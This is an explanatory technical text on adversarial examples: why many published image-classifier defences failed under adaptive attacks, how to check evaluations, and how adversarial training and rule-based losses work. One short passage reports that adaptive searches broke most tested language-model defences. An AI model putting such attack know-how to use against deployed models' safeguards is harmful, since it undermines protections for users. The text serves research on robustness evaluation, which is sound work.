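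Randomness makes gradients unreliable in a different way. Xie and colleagues defended a network by randomly resizing and padding each photograph, so a gradient computed for one placement may be wrong for the next. They tested the defence by searching against a fixed set of placements, which left 32.8% accuracy, and considered it computationally impossible to search over many more. Athalye and colleagues drew new placements at every step and averaged the gradients. This reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted a success only if the network was wrong in all ten of ten trials.

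Long computations can also make a gradient search fail, because backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all the steps. The product of a hundred slopes is about 10⁻³⁰ if each is 0.5, and about 10³⁰ if each is 2. PixelDefend uses such a long chain of steps to change each image into one to which a generative model assigns a higher probability, before the classifier labels it. Song and colleagues, who designed it, reported 46% accuracy and thought a gradient search through the whole system was impractical. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 9% by using a substitute gradient.

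### Which defences survived in 2018?

These cases come from a survey by Athalye and colleagues of defences presented at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They examined the nine that claimed to withstand a searcher with full access to the network but offered no proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and their attacks reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of those seven.

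The partial exception was Defense-GAN, which kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. It replaces each digit with a similar one from an image generator. Athalye and colleagues found counterexamples among the generator's images, which a perfect Defense-GAN would have passed to the classifier unchanged. The real version reproduces them imperfectly, and the errors happen to stop many of them from fooling the classifier.

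Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions at about the same time, partly by using simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), a search that needs no gradient. SPSA shifts every pixel up or down at random by a small amount, then makes the opposite shifts, and compares the two margins. Averaging many such comparisons gives an estimate of the slope. This can work even where the exact gradient is zero, because the shifts can cross a jump. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, first under the kind of search that each defence's designers had used. ImageNet is a set of photographs in 1,000 categories.

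| Defence | Images | ε | Designers' search | Stronger search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75 | about 10 |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 2/255 | 15 | 0 |
| Random resizing | ImageNet | 2/255 | 36 | under 1 |
| Learned denoiser | ImageNet | 2/255 | 75 | 0 |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 47 | just under 47 |

The denoiser is a neural network that cleans each photograph before the classifier labels it. It had won a competition against more than 100 searches, all built without knowledge of the defence. Its designers also tested it against a search that used the classifier's weights, but that search looked for counterexamples to the classifier alone, and most of these failed once the denoiser was added. But the denoiser and the classifier together form one network with ordinary gradients, and running plain PGD on the whole network reduced accuracy to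 0%.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on the counterexamples that PGD finds, remained effective in both studies. Such a network kept 51% accuracy against SPSA alone, and only 0.2% of images had a counterexample that SPSA found and PGD missed. Uesato and colleagues call this result far from conclusive, but it is consistent with Mądry and colleagues' finding that PGD runs from many starting points end at similar losses.

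### Searching for the wrong thing

Defence designers responded by testing more carefully, with adaptive searches that they fitted to the particular defence. Almost no new defences came with such a test in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. But *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and overturned the claims for all of them, using only well-known tools.

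The original tests often reused a search that had beaten an earlier defence, without working out what had to change. Tramèr and colleagues also found a deeper problem: the loss was often inconsistent, meaning that a higher loss did not always give a stronger attack. With such a loss, even a perfect optimiser can end at an input that does not violate the property.

A search that finds nothing can easily mislead when a defence includes a detector that rejects suspicious images, because a counterexample must then receive a wrong label and also get past the detector. Uesato and colleagues tested a detector that uses a generative model to flag unlikely images. It caught 99.7% of the images from a search that aimed only for a wrong label, while flagging 1% of ordinary photographs. When they added the generative model's score to the loss, so that the search also made the image look likely, the detector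 caught none of the new images.

A more recent defence changes what counts as a wrong answer. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, studied networks that have a second, "dummy" version of every label. Training steers altered photographs of cats towards "dummy cat", and the system then reports "dummy cat" as "cat". Let z_y be the score of the correct label and z_d the score of its dummy. Standard searches lower

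z_y − (the highest other score),

but the margin of the property is

max(z_y, z_d) − (the highest score outside this pair).

Suppose the scores are 4 for "cat", 5 for "dummy cat" and 3 for "dog". The standard formula gives a margin of 4 − 5 = −1, which looks like a counterexample. But the system correctly reports a cat, and the true margin is 5 − 3 = 2. A search that uses the standard formula can keep raising the "dummy cat" score without getting any closer to a real error.

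One dummy-class network for CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 58.61% under AutoAttack, which takes 4,900 steps. Yu and colleagues' search lowers the scores of the label and its dummy together, with more weight on whichever is higher. It brought robust accuracy below AutoAttack's figure after three steps and to 32.01% after 100, and a longer version brought it to 29.52%. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 44.0% under AutoAttack. The dummy-class network had looked much more robust than that one but turned out to be less robust, although the two also differ in architecture.

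AutoAttack's variety of methods didn't help in the dummy-class case, because all four of its searches have the same goal and its fixed settings don't adjust to a new way of reading the network's output. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody can automate adapting a search to a defence, and the dummy-class result supports that conclusion.

Much the same has happened with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested twelve defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Searches adapted to each defence raised the rate above 90% for most of them.

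### Stopping too soon

Even a search with a good gradient and the right goal may stop before it reaches a counterexample. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, tested defences that compress and restore each photograph before a network labels it. One of them uses a learned compression model called CRDR, which fills in realistic detail when it restores the photograph. With changes of up to 4/255, its robust accuracy on ImageNet depended heavily on the number of PGD steps:

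| Steps | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy (%) | 36.1 | 23.3 | 20.8 | 19.9 | 19.2 |

A ten-step search, the default in the study, overestimates this defence's robustness by almost a factor of two. Räber and colleagues argue that realistic detail makes a defence harder to break. The 400-step results still support this, since the version of CRDR with less realistic detail kept only 7.7%. But their ten-step comparisons probably overstate how robust the defences are.

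In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write that gradient searches on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but they mention a case that needed a million. They see little point in claiming robustness only against short searches, because hardly any realistic attacker could compute 100 steps but not 1,000.

Running a search for more steps can't make up for too few starts, because a search stuck in network A's wide dent stays there however long it runs. Carlini and colleagues report that ten or more random starts have worked well in earlier studies, but a search with ten starts found no counterexample for the handwritten 8.

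### Checks on a search

A tester who can't know the true robust accuracy can still check whether the search behaves as it should. Athalye and colleagues listed several warning signs, and Carlini and colleagues extended them into a long checklist but warned that its items are "neither necessary nor sufficient". The cases above show why.

Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to check whether a search ran long enough. If many more counterexamples appear, the search was too short. A search against the CRDR defence fails this check at 50 steps and nearly passes at 200. But a stuck search also passes. On network A with rounding, for example, PGD gives the same result after ten steps as after a million.

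If every pixel can change by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, any photograph can become a uniform grey, so no network can do better than guessing. With no limit on the changes, a search for counterexamples should succeed on every photograph, and a search that doesn't is faulty.

Räber and colleagues used a milder version of this check to expose a problem with another defence, based on a compression model called Hyperprior. The defence labeled 79.2% of unaltered photographs correctly, and still 77.8% when PGD took 400 steps and could change each pixel by up to 16/255. Accuracy was 76.6% when they replaced the gradient through the compression model with random noise, so the real gradient had been no more useful to the attack than noise. When they instead used the gradient of a separate network trained to imitate Hyperprior, ten steps at 4/255 reduced accuracy to 1.0%. The step check would have missed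 this problem, because accuracy under ordinary PGD at 4/255 was about 79% after both 10 and 400 steps.

A search that succeeds at large ε can still miss many counterexamples at small ε, because counterexamples are plentiful in a large region and even a mediocre search will find some. This limits Räber and colleagues' argument that a defence's accuracy at small ε is more likely to be genuine if the defence fails at large ε. In their own figures, ten steps reduced the CRDR defence's accuracy to 13.9% at 16/255, so the search was clearly working, but the same ten steps overestimated its accuracy by 17 points at 4/255.

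**A gradient search should do at least as well as a search without gradients**, because a tester with full access to the network has more information. Xiao and colleagues' network fails this check. In the earlier comparison of AutoAttack's four searches, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did better than all three gradient searches. Buckman and colleagues' own results contained a similar warning sign. Counterexamples made for a different network reduced their defence's accuracy to 67%, while their direct search had left it at 80%.

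Two searches have to be compared image by image. Suppose each finds counterexamples for five of the same ten photographs, but only two photographs are in both sets. Each search alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but together they find counterexamples for eight photographs, so the true figure is at most 20%. The averages don't show that each search missed counterexamples for three photographs that the other found.

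Passing this check means less if both searches share a weakness. Carlini and colleagues note that the gradient-free searches of the time did poorly on randomised networks. If both searches use the standard margin on a network with dummy classes, both optimise the wrong objective.

### Planting a counterexample

A more direct check is to run the search on a network known to have a counterexample. Network A can serve as this test for network B, which differs only in the depth of the narrow dent. PGD from 20 starts finds the counterexample in A only 64% of the time, so finding nothing in B with the same search is weak evidence that B has none. With 59 starts, PGD finds the one in A 95% of the time, so finding nothing in B would be stronger evidence, but it still wouldn't rule out a dent much narrower than the one in A.

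Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, developed a version of this test for image classifiers:

1. Take a photograph and the region around it. Draw many random images from well inside the region, and one or more from its boundary.
2. Run all these images through the defended network, up to but not including the last layer.
3. Train a new last layer with only two labels, one for the photograph and the inner images and the other for the boundary images. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this photograph.
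4. Run the original search on the modified network. Each boundary image is now a counterexample, so the search should find one.
5. Give a purely random search about as many tries, to see how hard the test is.

The search passes the test if it succeeds on at least 95% of photographs and clearly beats random search. The tester can adjust the difficulty, for example by moving the border between the two labels closer to the boundary images, which leaves less room for counterexamples. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the search almost always succeeds. The search fails the test if no version is easy enough for that, or if random search does about as well on the version that is.

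The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences. Nobody had yet broken the other two, so they show whether the test can predict that a defence will be broken.

For a defence by Sarkar and colleagues, the original search found the planted counterexample for only 4% of photographs. It missed the others because a programming error let some layers of the network keep adjusting while the search ran. With the error fixed and 75 steps instead of 20, the search found the planted counterexample for every photograph. On the real defence, the corrected search reduced robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

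The other was a detector by Yang and colleagues. Zimmermann and colleagues use two tests for detectors. The search has to find a planted counterexample that the detector accepts in the first test, and one that it rejects in the second. A search that ignores the detector is unlikely to pass both. The original search scored 26% and 63%. A search that took the detector into account scored 99% and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

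A search with a low score can still find counterexamples. For four of the thirteen defences, the improved search broke the defence but still failed the test, which suggests that a stronger search could find more.

Two flawed evaluations passed the planted test, so a high score doesn't guarantee a good evaluation either. For one defence, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. For the other defence, by Sen and colleagues, the search itself worked, but the evaluation set it to move away from the network's label instead of the correct one. As a result, when the network had already mislabelled a photograph, the search sometimes corrected the mistake. The planted test couldn't reveal this flaw because the modified network labels every starting photograph correctly.

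Dummy classes would cause a similar problem. They are part of the last layer, which the test replaces, so a standard search could pass the test on the modified network and still optimise for the wrong objective on the real one. To avoid this, the tester would have to plant the counterexample in a network that keeps its dummy classes, which would require understanding how the defence works before designing the test.

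## What does training against the counterexamples achieve?

Adversarial training did better than most other defences in the last section's re-tests. Its effectiveness depends heavily on the search that supplies its training examples, because training corrects the network only in the regions the search has covered.

### One training step

Mądry and colleagues write the goal as two nested problems. Let θ stand for the network's weights, L for the loss and C(x) for the region around a training example x with label y. The goal is

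min over θ of the mean, over all examples (x, y), of [ max over x′ in C(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ].

Training therefore minimises the worst-case error from the first section, and the search for counterexamples is the inner maximisation. Because the maximum is inside the minimum, the search comes after the choice of weights and can exploit them. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* describes this as an adversary who knows all the weights and adapts to them.

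For CIFAR-10, one training step goes like this:

1. Take a small batch of photographs with their correct labels.
2. Run PGD on each photograph from a random point in its region. Mądry and colleagues take seven steps of 2/255, with ε at 8/255.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, at the altered photographs and with the original labels.
4. Move the weights a little way against the average of these gradients.

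The search starts over each time a photograph comes up again, because the weights have changed and the old counterexample may no longer be one. With seven search steps, each training step needs eight backward passes instead of one.

The tutorial chapter reports results for a small MNIST network when each pixel of the input image can change by up to 0.1. PGD makes the network mislabel 71% of the test digits after ordinary training and 2.8% after adversarial training. Doubling the number of PGD steps hardly changes the 2.8% figure.

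### Danskin's theorem

Step 3 takes a shortcut. The worst input depends on the weights, so one might expect to have to work out how it moves when they change. A theorem by Danskin says that this is unnecessary. Let φ(θ) be the highest loss in the region. If x* is the only input that reaches it, then

∇φ(θ) = ∇L(θ, x*),

where both gradients are with respect to the weights and x* is held fixed. A small change to the weights may shift the worst input slightly, but the loss is nearly level around its peak, so the shift makes almost no difference.

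Network A from the first section illustrates the theorem. Suppose training can change only the depths of its two dents, a = 0.8 for the wide one and c = 1.2 for the narrow one, and the loss is −h(x). Suppose also that the search reaches the worst input, x = 0.7. The loss there grows with c and does not depend on a, so a training step of 0.3 lowers c to 0.9. This turns network A into network B, which satisfies the property.

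The theorem requires an exact maximum, and PGD doesn't guarantee one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that an input short of the maximum can give a useless direction for updating the weights, or none. Both happen on network A. From a single random start, 55% of searches stay on a flat part of the graph, where neither depth affects the margin, so the weights don't change. Another 40% end in the wide dent, and the training step makes that dent shallower but leaves the counterexample at 0.7 in place. Only the remaining 5% lead to the right repair.

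Mądry and colleagues have a partial answer. The input that PGD finds is usually the worst in some smaller region, so the training step makes progress against any search confined to that region. For a search stuck in the wide dent, that region could be everything from −1 to 0.65, which is only part of what the property covers. Repetition helps more, because each pass through the data brings a new random start. After 59 passes, the search has had a 95% chance of entering the narrow dent at least once.

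The theorem also gives a simple gradient only when there is a single worst input. Mądry and colleagues claimed that the gradient at any one of several tied worst inputs still shows how to lower the highest loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample to this claim. A simple case shows what goes wrong. Suppose a network has two weights, u and v, both currently 0, and two inputs tie for the worst:

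loss at the first input = 1 + 2u + v

loss at the second input = 1 − 2u + v

If the search returns the first input, a training step of size 0.1 moves u to −0.2 and v to −0.1. The loss at the first input falls to 0.5, but the loss at the second rises to 1.3, so the highest loss rises. A smaller step would also raise it. Lowering v alone would have reduced both losses. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) attributes the problem to relying on one worst input per example, since correcting the network at that input can make it more vulnerable at others.

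Latorre and colleagues built a method that looks for a better direction in which to update the network's weights, and on CIFAR-10 it made networks robust faster early in training. But plain PGD training still gave better results on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, a common rescaling layer, and they write that current theory can't explain why. Danskin's theorem gives a reason to try adversarial training, but the evidence that it works comes from experiments.

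### When the search in training is too weak

The search takes up most of the computing time, and FGSM shortens it to a single step. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against FGSM. The network correctly labeled 95.1% of the photographs altered by FGSM and 90.3% of unaltered ones, but 0.0% of those altered by PGD.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that small changes to the one-step search determine whether this happens. They trained the same kind of network in several ways and tested each version with 50-step PGD from ten starts at ε = 8/255.

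| Search used in training | Accuracy, unaltered (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the photograph itself | 85.2 | 0.0 | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.3 | 44.0 | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.8 | 46.1 | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.1 | 0.0 | 12 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.5 | 50.7 | 69 |

The two failures don't show in the second column. Their accuracy on unaltered photographs is the highest of the FGSM versions, except for one near tie. Wong and colleagues named the failure catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero, even on the training photographs. In ordinary overfitting, a network does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) explains that here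 the network overfits to the weak search. The paper also reports the same collapse with a one-step search other than FGSM.

Wong and colleagues suggest that the search has to reach the whole region. FGSM from the photograph changes almost every pixel by exactly ε, up or down, and so does a step of 16/255 from a random start, after projection back into the region. The network never trains on anything in between. In one dimension, with a region from −1 to 1, such a search would try only the two ends. Network A has a margin of 1 at both ends, so there would be nothing for training to correct.

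Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed account in *SORA*. They took a network that had collapsed during training at 8/255 and tested it with FGSM steps of other sizes. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. Training had lowered the loss where the fixed step landed, and the loss surface had bent upwards between there and the original photograph. The slope at the photograph then no longer leads to bad inputs, so FGSM produces easy examples, and training on them doesn't undo the damage. The last section described defences whose designers had made gradients useless by accident. Here training makes them useless, because a network can get a low loss either by being robust or by making the search fail.

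The collapse often takes less than one pass through the data. Teymourian and colleagues predict it by comparing the slope at the start of the FGSM step with the slope at the end. The two point the same way on a straight surface and diverge as the surface bends. In one run, their agreement began to fall about 50 batches before a visible gap opened between accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD. Measuring it needs almost no extra computation, since training already computes both slopes. Their method, SORA, shortens the steps when the slopes diverge and also varies the step size at random. It avoided the collapse in all their experiments.

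Wong and colleagues concluded from their successful runs that training doesn't need a strong search, even though testing does. But a random start may only delay the collapse. In *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021), plain FGSM training collapsed after about 30 passes through the data and the random-start version after about 180, while training with seven steps of PGD stayed stable. Wong and colleagues' fast runs were much shorter than 180 passes. They also recommend checking accuracy under PGD on a few training photographs during training, and stopping when it drops. The check works only because PGD is a stronger search than the one used in training. Stopping early partly rescued the first version in the table, which reached 38.9% accuracy under PGD and 71.1% on unaltered photographs.

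### How far has this come on CIFAR-10?

RobustBench ranks published networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger search if someone has found one. In April 2026 its list for CIFAR-10, with ε at 8/255, included these entries:

| Network | Unaltered photographs (%) | Best known robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 (ranked first) | 93.7 | 73.7 |
| MeanSparse, 2024 (second) | 93.6 | 73.1 |
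| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1 | 44.0 |
| Wong and colleagues | 83.3 | 43.2 |
| Ordinary training | 94.8 | 0.0 |

MeanSparse adds an extra operation to the top-ranked network. The operation appears to raise robust accuracy to 75.3% under plain AutoAttack, but a search adapted to it lowers this to 73.1%, slightly below the figure for the network without it.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached first place mostly through scale. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so they added 300 million synthetic ones from an image generator. The search takes ten steps for each image, so a training step takes about nine times as much computation as usual. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, a large number for images of just 32 × 32 pixels. By the rule of thumb they use, training the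 7-billion-parameter language model Llama took about 4 × 10²², at most about 40 times as many.

The measured loss in ordinary accuracy depends on which networks are compared. The first-place network is only 1.1 points below RobustBench's ordinarily trained one, but the latter is smaller and was trained without synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks with the best ordinary classifiers. On unaltered photographs, the robust networks were on average 12.0 points less accurate than the best classifier, which reaches 99.5%, and 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The ten most robust were 5.9 points below the best classifier. The loss also depends on network size. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, PGD training lowered ordinary accuracy from 92.7% to 79.4% in a narrow network, but only from 95.2% to 87.3%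 in one ten times as wide. After PGD training, some very small MNIST networks assigned every image the same digit.

More scale would help only slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million images and fitted a formula to the results:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

In the formula, N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became. The formula predicts that, with perfect synthetic images, robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

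Some of the remaining error may come from the property rather than the network. AutoAttack found counterexamples to the first-place network for 2,629 of the 10,000 test photographs, and three members of the research team tried to label the altered images. On average they got about 64% right. If people are also counted as correct on the other 7,371 images, their accuracy is 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the altered images invalid because they no longer showed the labeled object clearly or now showed something else. For those photographs, the claim that no change of up to 8/255 should alter the label is false. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.5%. The study is small, with three labelers from the same team, but it suggests that perfect robustness at this ε is the wrong goal.

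### Training on generated scenes

Nugent and Deng use their scene generators for training as well as testing, which covers a much wider range of inputs than small changes to a photograph. The four generators are fast enough to make new images for every training step:

| Task | Parameters | What the network has to do | Scenes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normals | 25 | Estimate which way each point of a wavy, chequered surface faces | 8,700 |
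| Chair-Simple | 13 | Mark the pixels that belong to a chair | 870 |
| Chair-Full | 69 | The same, with up to eight objects in the room | 350 |
| Pose | 49 | Locate a person's joints in three dimensions | 320 |

The worst case is informative only if every scene has a recognisable answer. The generators therefore never leave only a chair's legs visible, and they build people's poses from recorded human movement. These constraints are meant to prevent the invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues encountered.

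The training algorithm, Simple-PAT, runs 16 CMA-ES searchers alongside the network. Each has its own cloud of candidate scenes. One training step works as follows:

1. Each searcher draws 14 scenes from its cloud. Another 32 come from the whole parameter space at random, which makes a batch of 256.
2. The network processes all 256 scenes, and the program computes its error on each.
3. Each searcher uses the errors on its own scenes to move its cloud towards the harder ones. It does this at every second step, so that it has more scenes to go on.
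4. The same 256 scenes serve as the training batch for updating the weights.

Every 40 steps, the algorithm replaces the four least useful searchers with new ones. It gives high ratings to searchers that have found large errors and are far from the others, which keeps all 16 from converging on the same failure.

PGD training restarts the search for every batch and uses only the final result in the update. Simple-PAT trains on every scene it tries and continues each search while the network changes. Because every evaluation contributes to training, a step takes about as long as one on random scenes. But each search has a changing objective and never finds an exact maximum, so Danskin's theorem supports this method even less than it supports PGD training.

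To measure where the scenes in the Normals task came from, Nugent and Deng divided six of the parameters into eight intervals each, which gives 262,144 boxes. Simple-PAT drew 40 times as many scenes from the most heavily used 1% of boxes as random sampling did, and 176 times as many from the top 0.1%. Training on random scenes would have to last 40 or 176 times as long to show the network scenes from those boxes as often.

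### How much did the worst case improve?

Nugent and Deng compared Simple-PAT with four alternatives, each trained five times per task on about 5 million scenes. Two train on random scenes and differ only in the rule for updating the network's weights, Adam or Muon. A third, CVaR, also draws random scenes but learns only from the worst 5% of each batch. Tilted training learns from the whole batch but counts scenes with a high loss much more heavily.

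They then ran the six searches described earlier on each network, with a million tries per search, and also tested each network on the worst scenes found for the other 24 networks on the same task. The figures therefore draw on 150 million tries per task. The table gives the average over five networks, with the median error on ordinary scenes in brackets.

| Task | Random scenes (Muon) | Best alternative | Simple-PAT |
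|---|---|---|---|
| Normals, degrees | 43.4 (0.89) | 37.4 (3.7) | 27 (1.7) |
| Chair-Simple, loss per pixel | 4.78 (0.000006) | 3.21 (0.00035) | 2.16 (0.00002) |
| Chair-Full, loss per pixel | 2.50 (0.00002) | 2.23 (0.00017) | 0.87 (0.00006) |
| Pose, millimetres | 742 (16) | 691 (40) | 389 (27) |

Across the four tasks, Simple-PAT reduced the worst error by a geometric mean factor of 2.11 compared with random scenes and 1.75 compared with the best alternative, which was CVaR for Pose and tilted training for the other tasks. The remaining errors are large. On its worst scenes, even a Simple-PAT network has a loss above 0.69, which is the loss of a network that gives every pixel a 50% chance of belonging to a chair.

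Training against the counterexamples roughly doubled or tripled the median error on all four tasks compared with Muon training on random scenes, but from a very low level. On Pose, the median error grew by 1.1 centimetres while the worst error shrank by 35 centimetres. Compared with Adam training, the median errors were about the same or lower.

### Weak searches hide the difference

Nugent and Deng also plotted the worst error against the strength of the attack, where an attack is a search method combined with a number of tries. They measured an attack's strength by the worst error it found in the networks trained on random scenes with Muon, and plotted that against the worst error it found in networks trained in other ways. On Normals, Chair-Full and Pose, the training methods have almost the same worst error under weak attacks, and clear differences appear only as the attacks get stronger.

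Some results for Normals show how misleading a weak search can be. These are average worst errors in degrees after a million tries, without the scenes from other networks:

| Search | Random scenes (Muon) | CVaR | Simple-PAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIRECT | 3.1 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| Random sampling | 8.2 | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| CMA-ES | 43.4 | 38.4 | 15.4 |
| Worst of all six | 43.4 | 38.4 | 25.6 |

A tester who relied on DIRECT would rank the three methods in exactly the wrong order. Random sampling would give the right order, but the tester would think that no network is wrong by much more than 8 degrees.

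To summarise the plots, Nugent and Deng fitted a straight line through the origin for each method. The slope shows how fast the worst error grows as the attack gets stronger, and is 1 by definition for Muon training on random scenes. The slopes for CVaR and tilted training were between 0.70 and 1.02, so focusing on the hardest of a set of random scenes achieved little. The slopes for Simple-PAT were between 0.08 and 0.45.

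Chair-Simple is the exception. There Simple-PAT looks much better even under weak attacks, and the strongest attacks narrow the gap. CMA-ES found an average worst loss of 4.52 in the networks trained on random scenes and only 0.072 in the Simple-PAT networks, an apparent 63-fold improvement. But TuRBO found losses averaging 1.71 in the same Simple-PAT networks, and with the scenes from other networks included, the improvement was only 2.2-fold. Simple-PAT trains against CMA-ES, so the pattern resembles a mild form of catastrophic overfitting, although differential evolution, which was not used in training, did little better than CMA-ES. Nugent and Deng's recommended quick check leaves out TuRBO, so it would have missed the worst of these failures.

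### Failures that training missed

On Normals, four of the five Simple-PAT networks had worst errors between 19 and 28 degrees, but the fifth reached 44. With only five runs, that one network made the advantage over three of the four alternatives statistically inconclusive. Nugent and Deng therefore trained 15 more. The average worst error was again 27 degrees, and the advantage over every alternative was now clear. However, two of the 15 still had worst errors above 40 degrees.

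The other Simple-PAT networks had an average error of only 15.7 degrees on the scenes behind these errors, so most runs learned to handle them. In the unlucky runs, the 16 searchers had probably failed to cover that part of the parameter space. Someone who trains a single network this way can't tell from the training method alone whether it is one of the unlucky ones.

The design of the generator also affects what a search can find. In an early version of the chair tasks, a scrambling function set an object's colour from its position and size, so even a slight move gave it an unrelated colour. This made the error change unpredictably between settings. On Chair-Simple, Simple-PAT then did no better than tilted training, and the evaluation was also less reliable. Six million tries against the Simple-PAT networks found an average worst loss of 1.13, while scenes taken from other networks gave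 3.11. In the final version, where colour has its own parameter, the two figures are 1.77 and 2.16.

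## How can a network be trained to obey a written rule?

Adversarial training searches for inputs that raise a loss, then adjusts the network to lower it. The losses so far have compared the network's output with a correct answer, but a written rule often doesn't specify one. For example, the head-on property of the collision-avoidance networks forbids "clear of conflict" but doesn't specify which of the four turns the network should advise. Training for such a property requires a loss computed from the rule itself.

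### From a rule to a search problem

Flinkow and colleagues start from rules of the form

for all x: if P(x), then Q(f(x)),

where f is the network, P is a condition on its input and Q is a condition on its output.

P becomes the input region. If P is a list of limits, such as "the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away", the region is a box with a lower and an upper limit for each input. An input that P doesn't mention keeps its full normal range. Q becomes a loss that grows as the output gets further from meeting the condition. PGD can then search the box for the input with the highest loss, using projection to stay inside it.

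Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019) explain in *DL2* that turning P into a loss as well works badly. The search would have to lower a sum of two terms, one for leaving the region and one for still satisfying Q. If one term is much larger, the search reduces that term and neglects the other. Projection keeps the search inside the region, so the first term is unnecessary.

A box can't express a limit on one input that depends on another, which some practical rules need. For example, if a rule applies when a drone is above a sloping line, the minimum height depends on the drone's horizontal position.

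### One rule in two logics

A differentiable logic is a recipe for turning a logical formula into a number with a gradient. Suppose the collision-avoidance network gives these scores at some head-on input: 0.2 for "clear of conflict", 0.5 for "weak left", 0.6 for "weak right", 0.3 for "strong left" and 0.7 for "strong right". The lowest score wins, so the network advises "clear of conflict" and breaks the rule. Written out, the rule is

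(weak left < clear) or (weak right < clear) or (strong left < clear) or (strong right < clear).

DL2, the logic of Fischer and colleagues, translates it in two steps:

1. The comparison a ≤ b becomes max(a − b, 0), the amount by which it fails. For the strict version, a < b, there is an extra fixed penalty if a and b are exactly equal. The four comparisons here give 0.3, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5.
2. "Or" becomes multiplication, so the loss is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.006.

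DL2 translates a logical formula into a loss, turning "and" into addition and "or" into multiplication. Losses are never negative, so a sum is zero exactly when every term is zero. A product is zero exactly when at least one factor is zero. The loss of any formula is therefore zero exactly when the formula holds.

Gödel logic is one of the fuzzy logics, which logicians developed long before machine learning to handle statements that are partly true. A value of 1 means true and 0 means false. As Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, set out, "and" takes the minimum of two values and "or" takes the maximum. The translation has three steps:

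1. Gödel logic has no built-in way to compare two scores, so the user has to choose one. For scores between 0 and 1, a simple choice is 1 minus the amount by which the comparison fails. This gives 0.7, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5.
2. "Or" takes the maximum, 0.9.
3. Training lowers losses, so the loss is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

With this choice, the Gödel loss is the size of the violation. The margin from the first section is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1.

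With the Gödel loss, training lowers only "strong left" and raises "clear of conflict", because a small change to "weak left", "weak right" or "strong right" has no effect on the loss. With the DL2 loss, training lowers all four turns, but mostly "strong left", whose comparison is closest to holding. The slope is 0.06 for "strong left" and 0.02, 0.015 and 0.012 for the other three. But the DL2 loss is a product, so it also shrinks quickly. If every comparison fails by half as much, it falls by a factor of 16, while the Gödel loss halves.

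### Why no logic has every desirable feature

Three features would be useful in an "and":

- Repetition changes nothing, so "A and A" has the same value as "A" (idempotence).
- Grouping changes nothing, so "(A and B) and C" has the same value as "A and (B and C)" (associativity).
- Every improvement counts. If either part comes closer to holding, the value of the whole improves (shadow-lifting).

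Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no operation has all three. A short argument shows why. Write A∘B for the value of "A and B". Then

A∘(A∘B) = (A∘A)∘B = A∘B,

where the first step uses grouping and the second uses repetition. If every improvement counts, two different values in the second place can never give the same result, so A∘B must equal B. The same argument from the other side, starting with (A∘B)∘B, shows that A∘B must equal A. Both can't be true when A and B differ.

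Every logic lacks some desirable property. In Gödel logic, when two conditions are joined by "and", improving the better-satisfied one doesn't change the loss. In DL2, writing a condition twice doubles its loss. In STL, which comes from a language for rules about signals that change over time, the result of joining conditions with "and" depends on how they are grouped.

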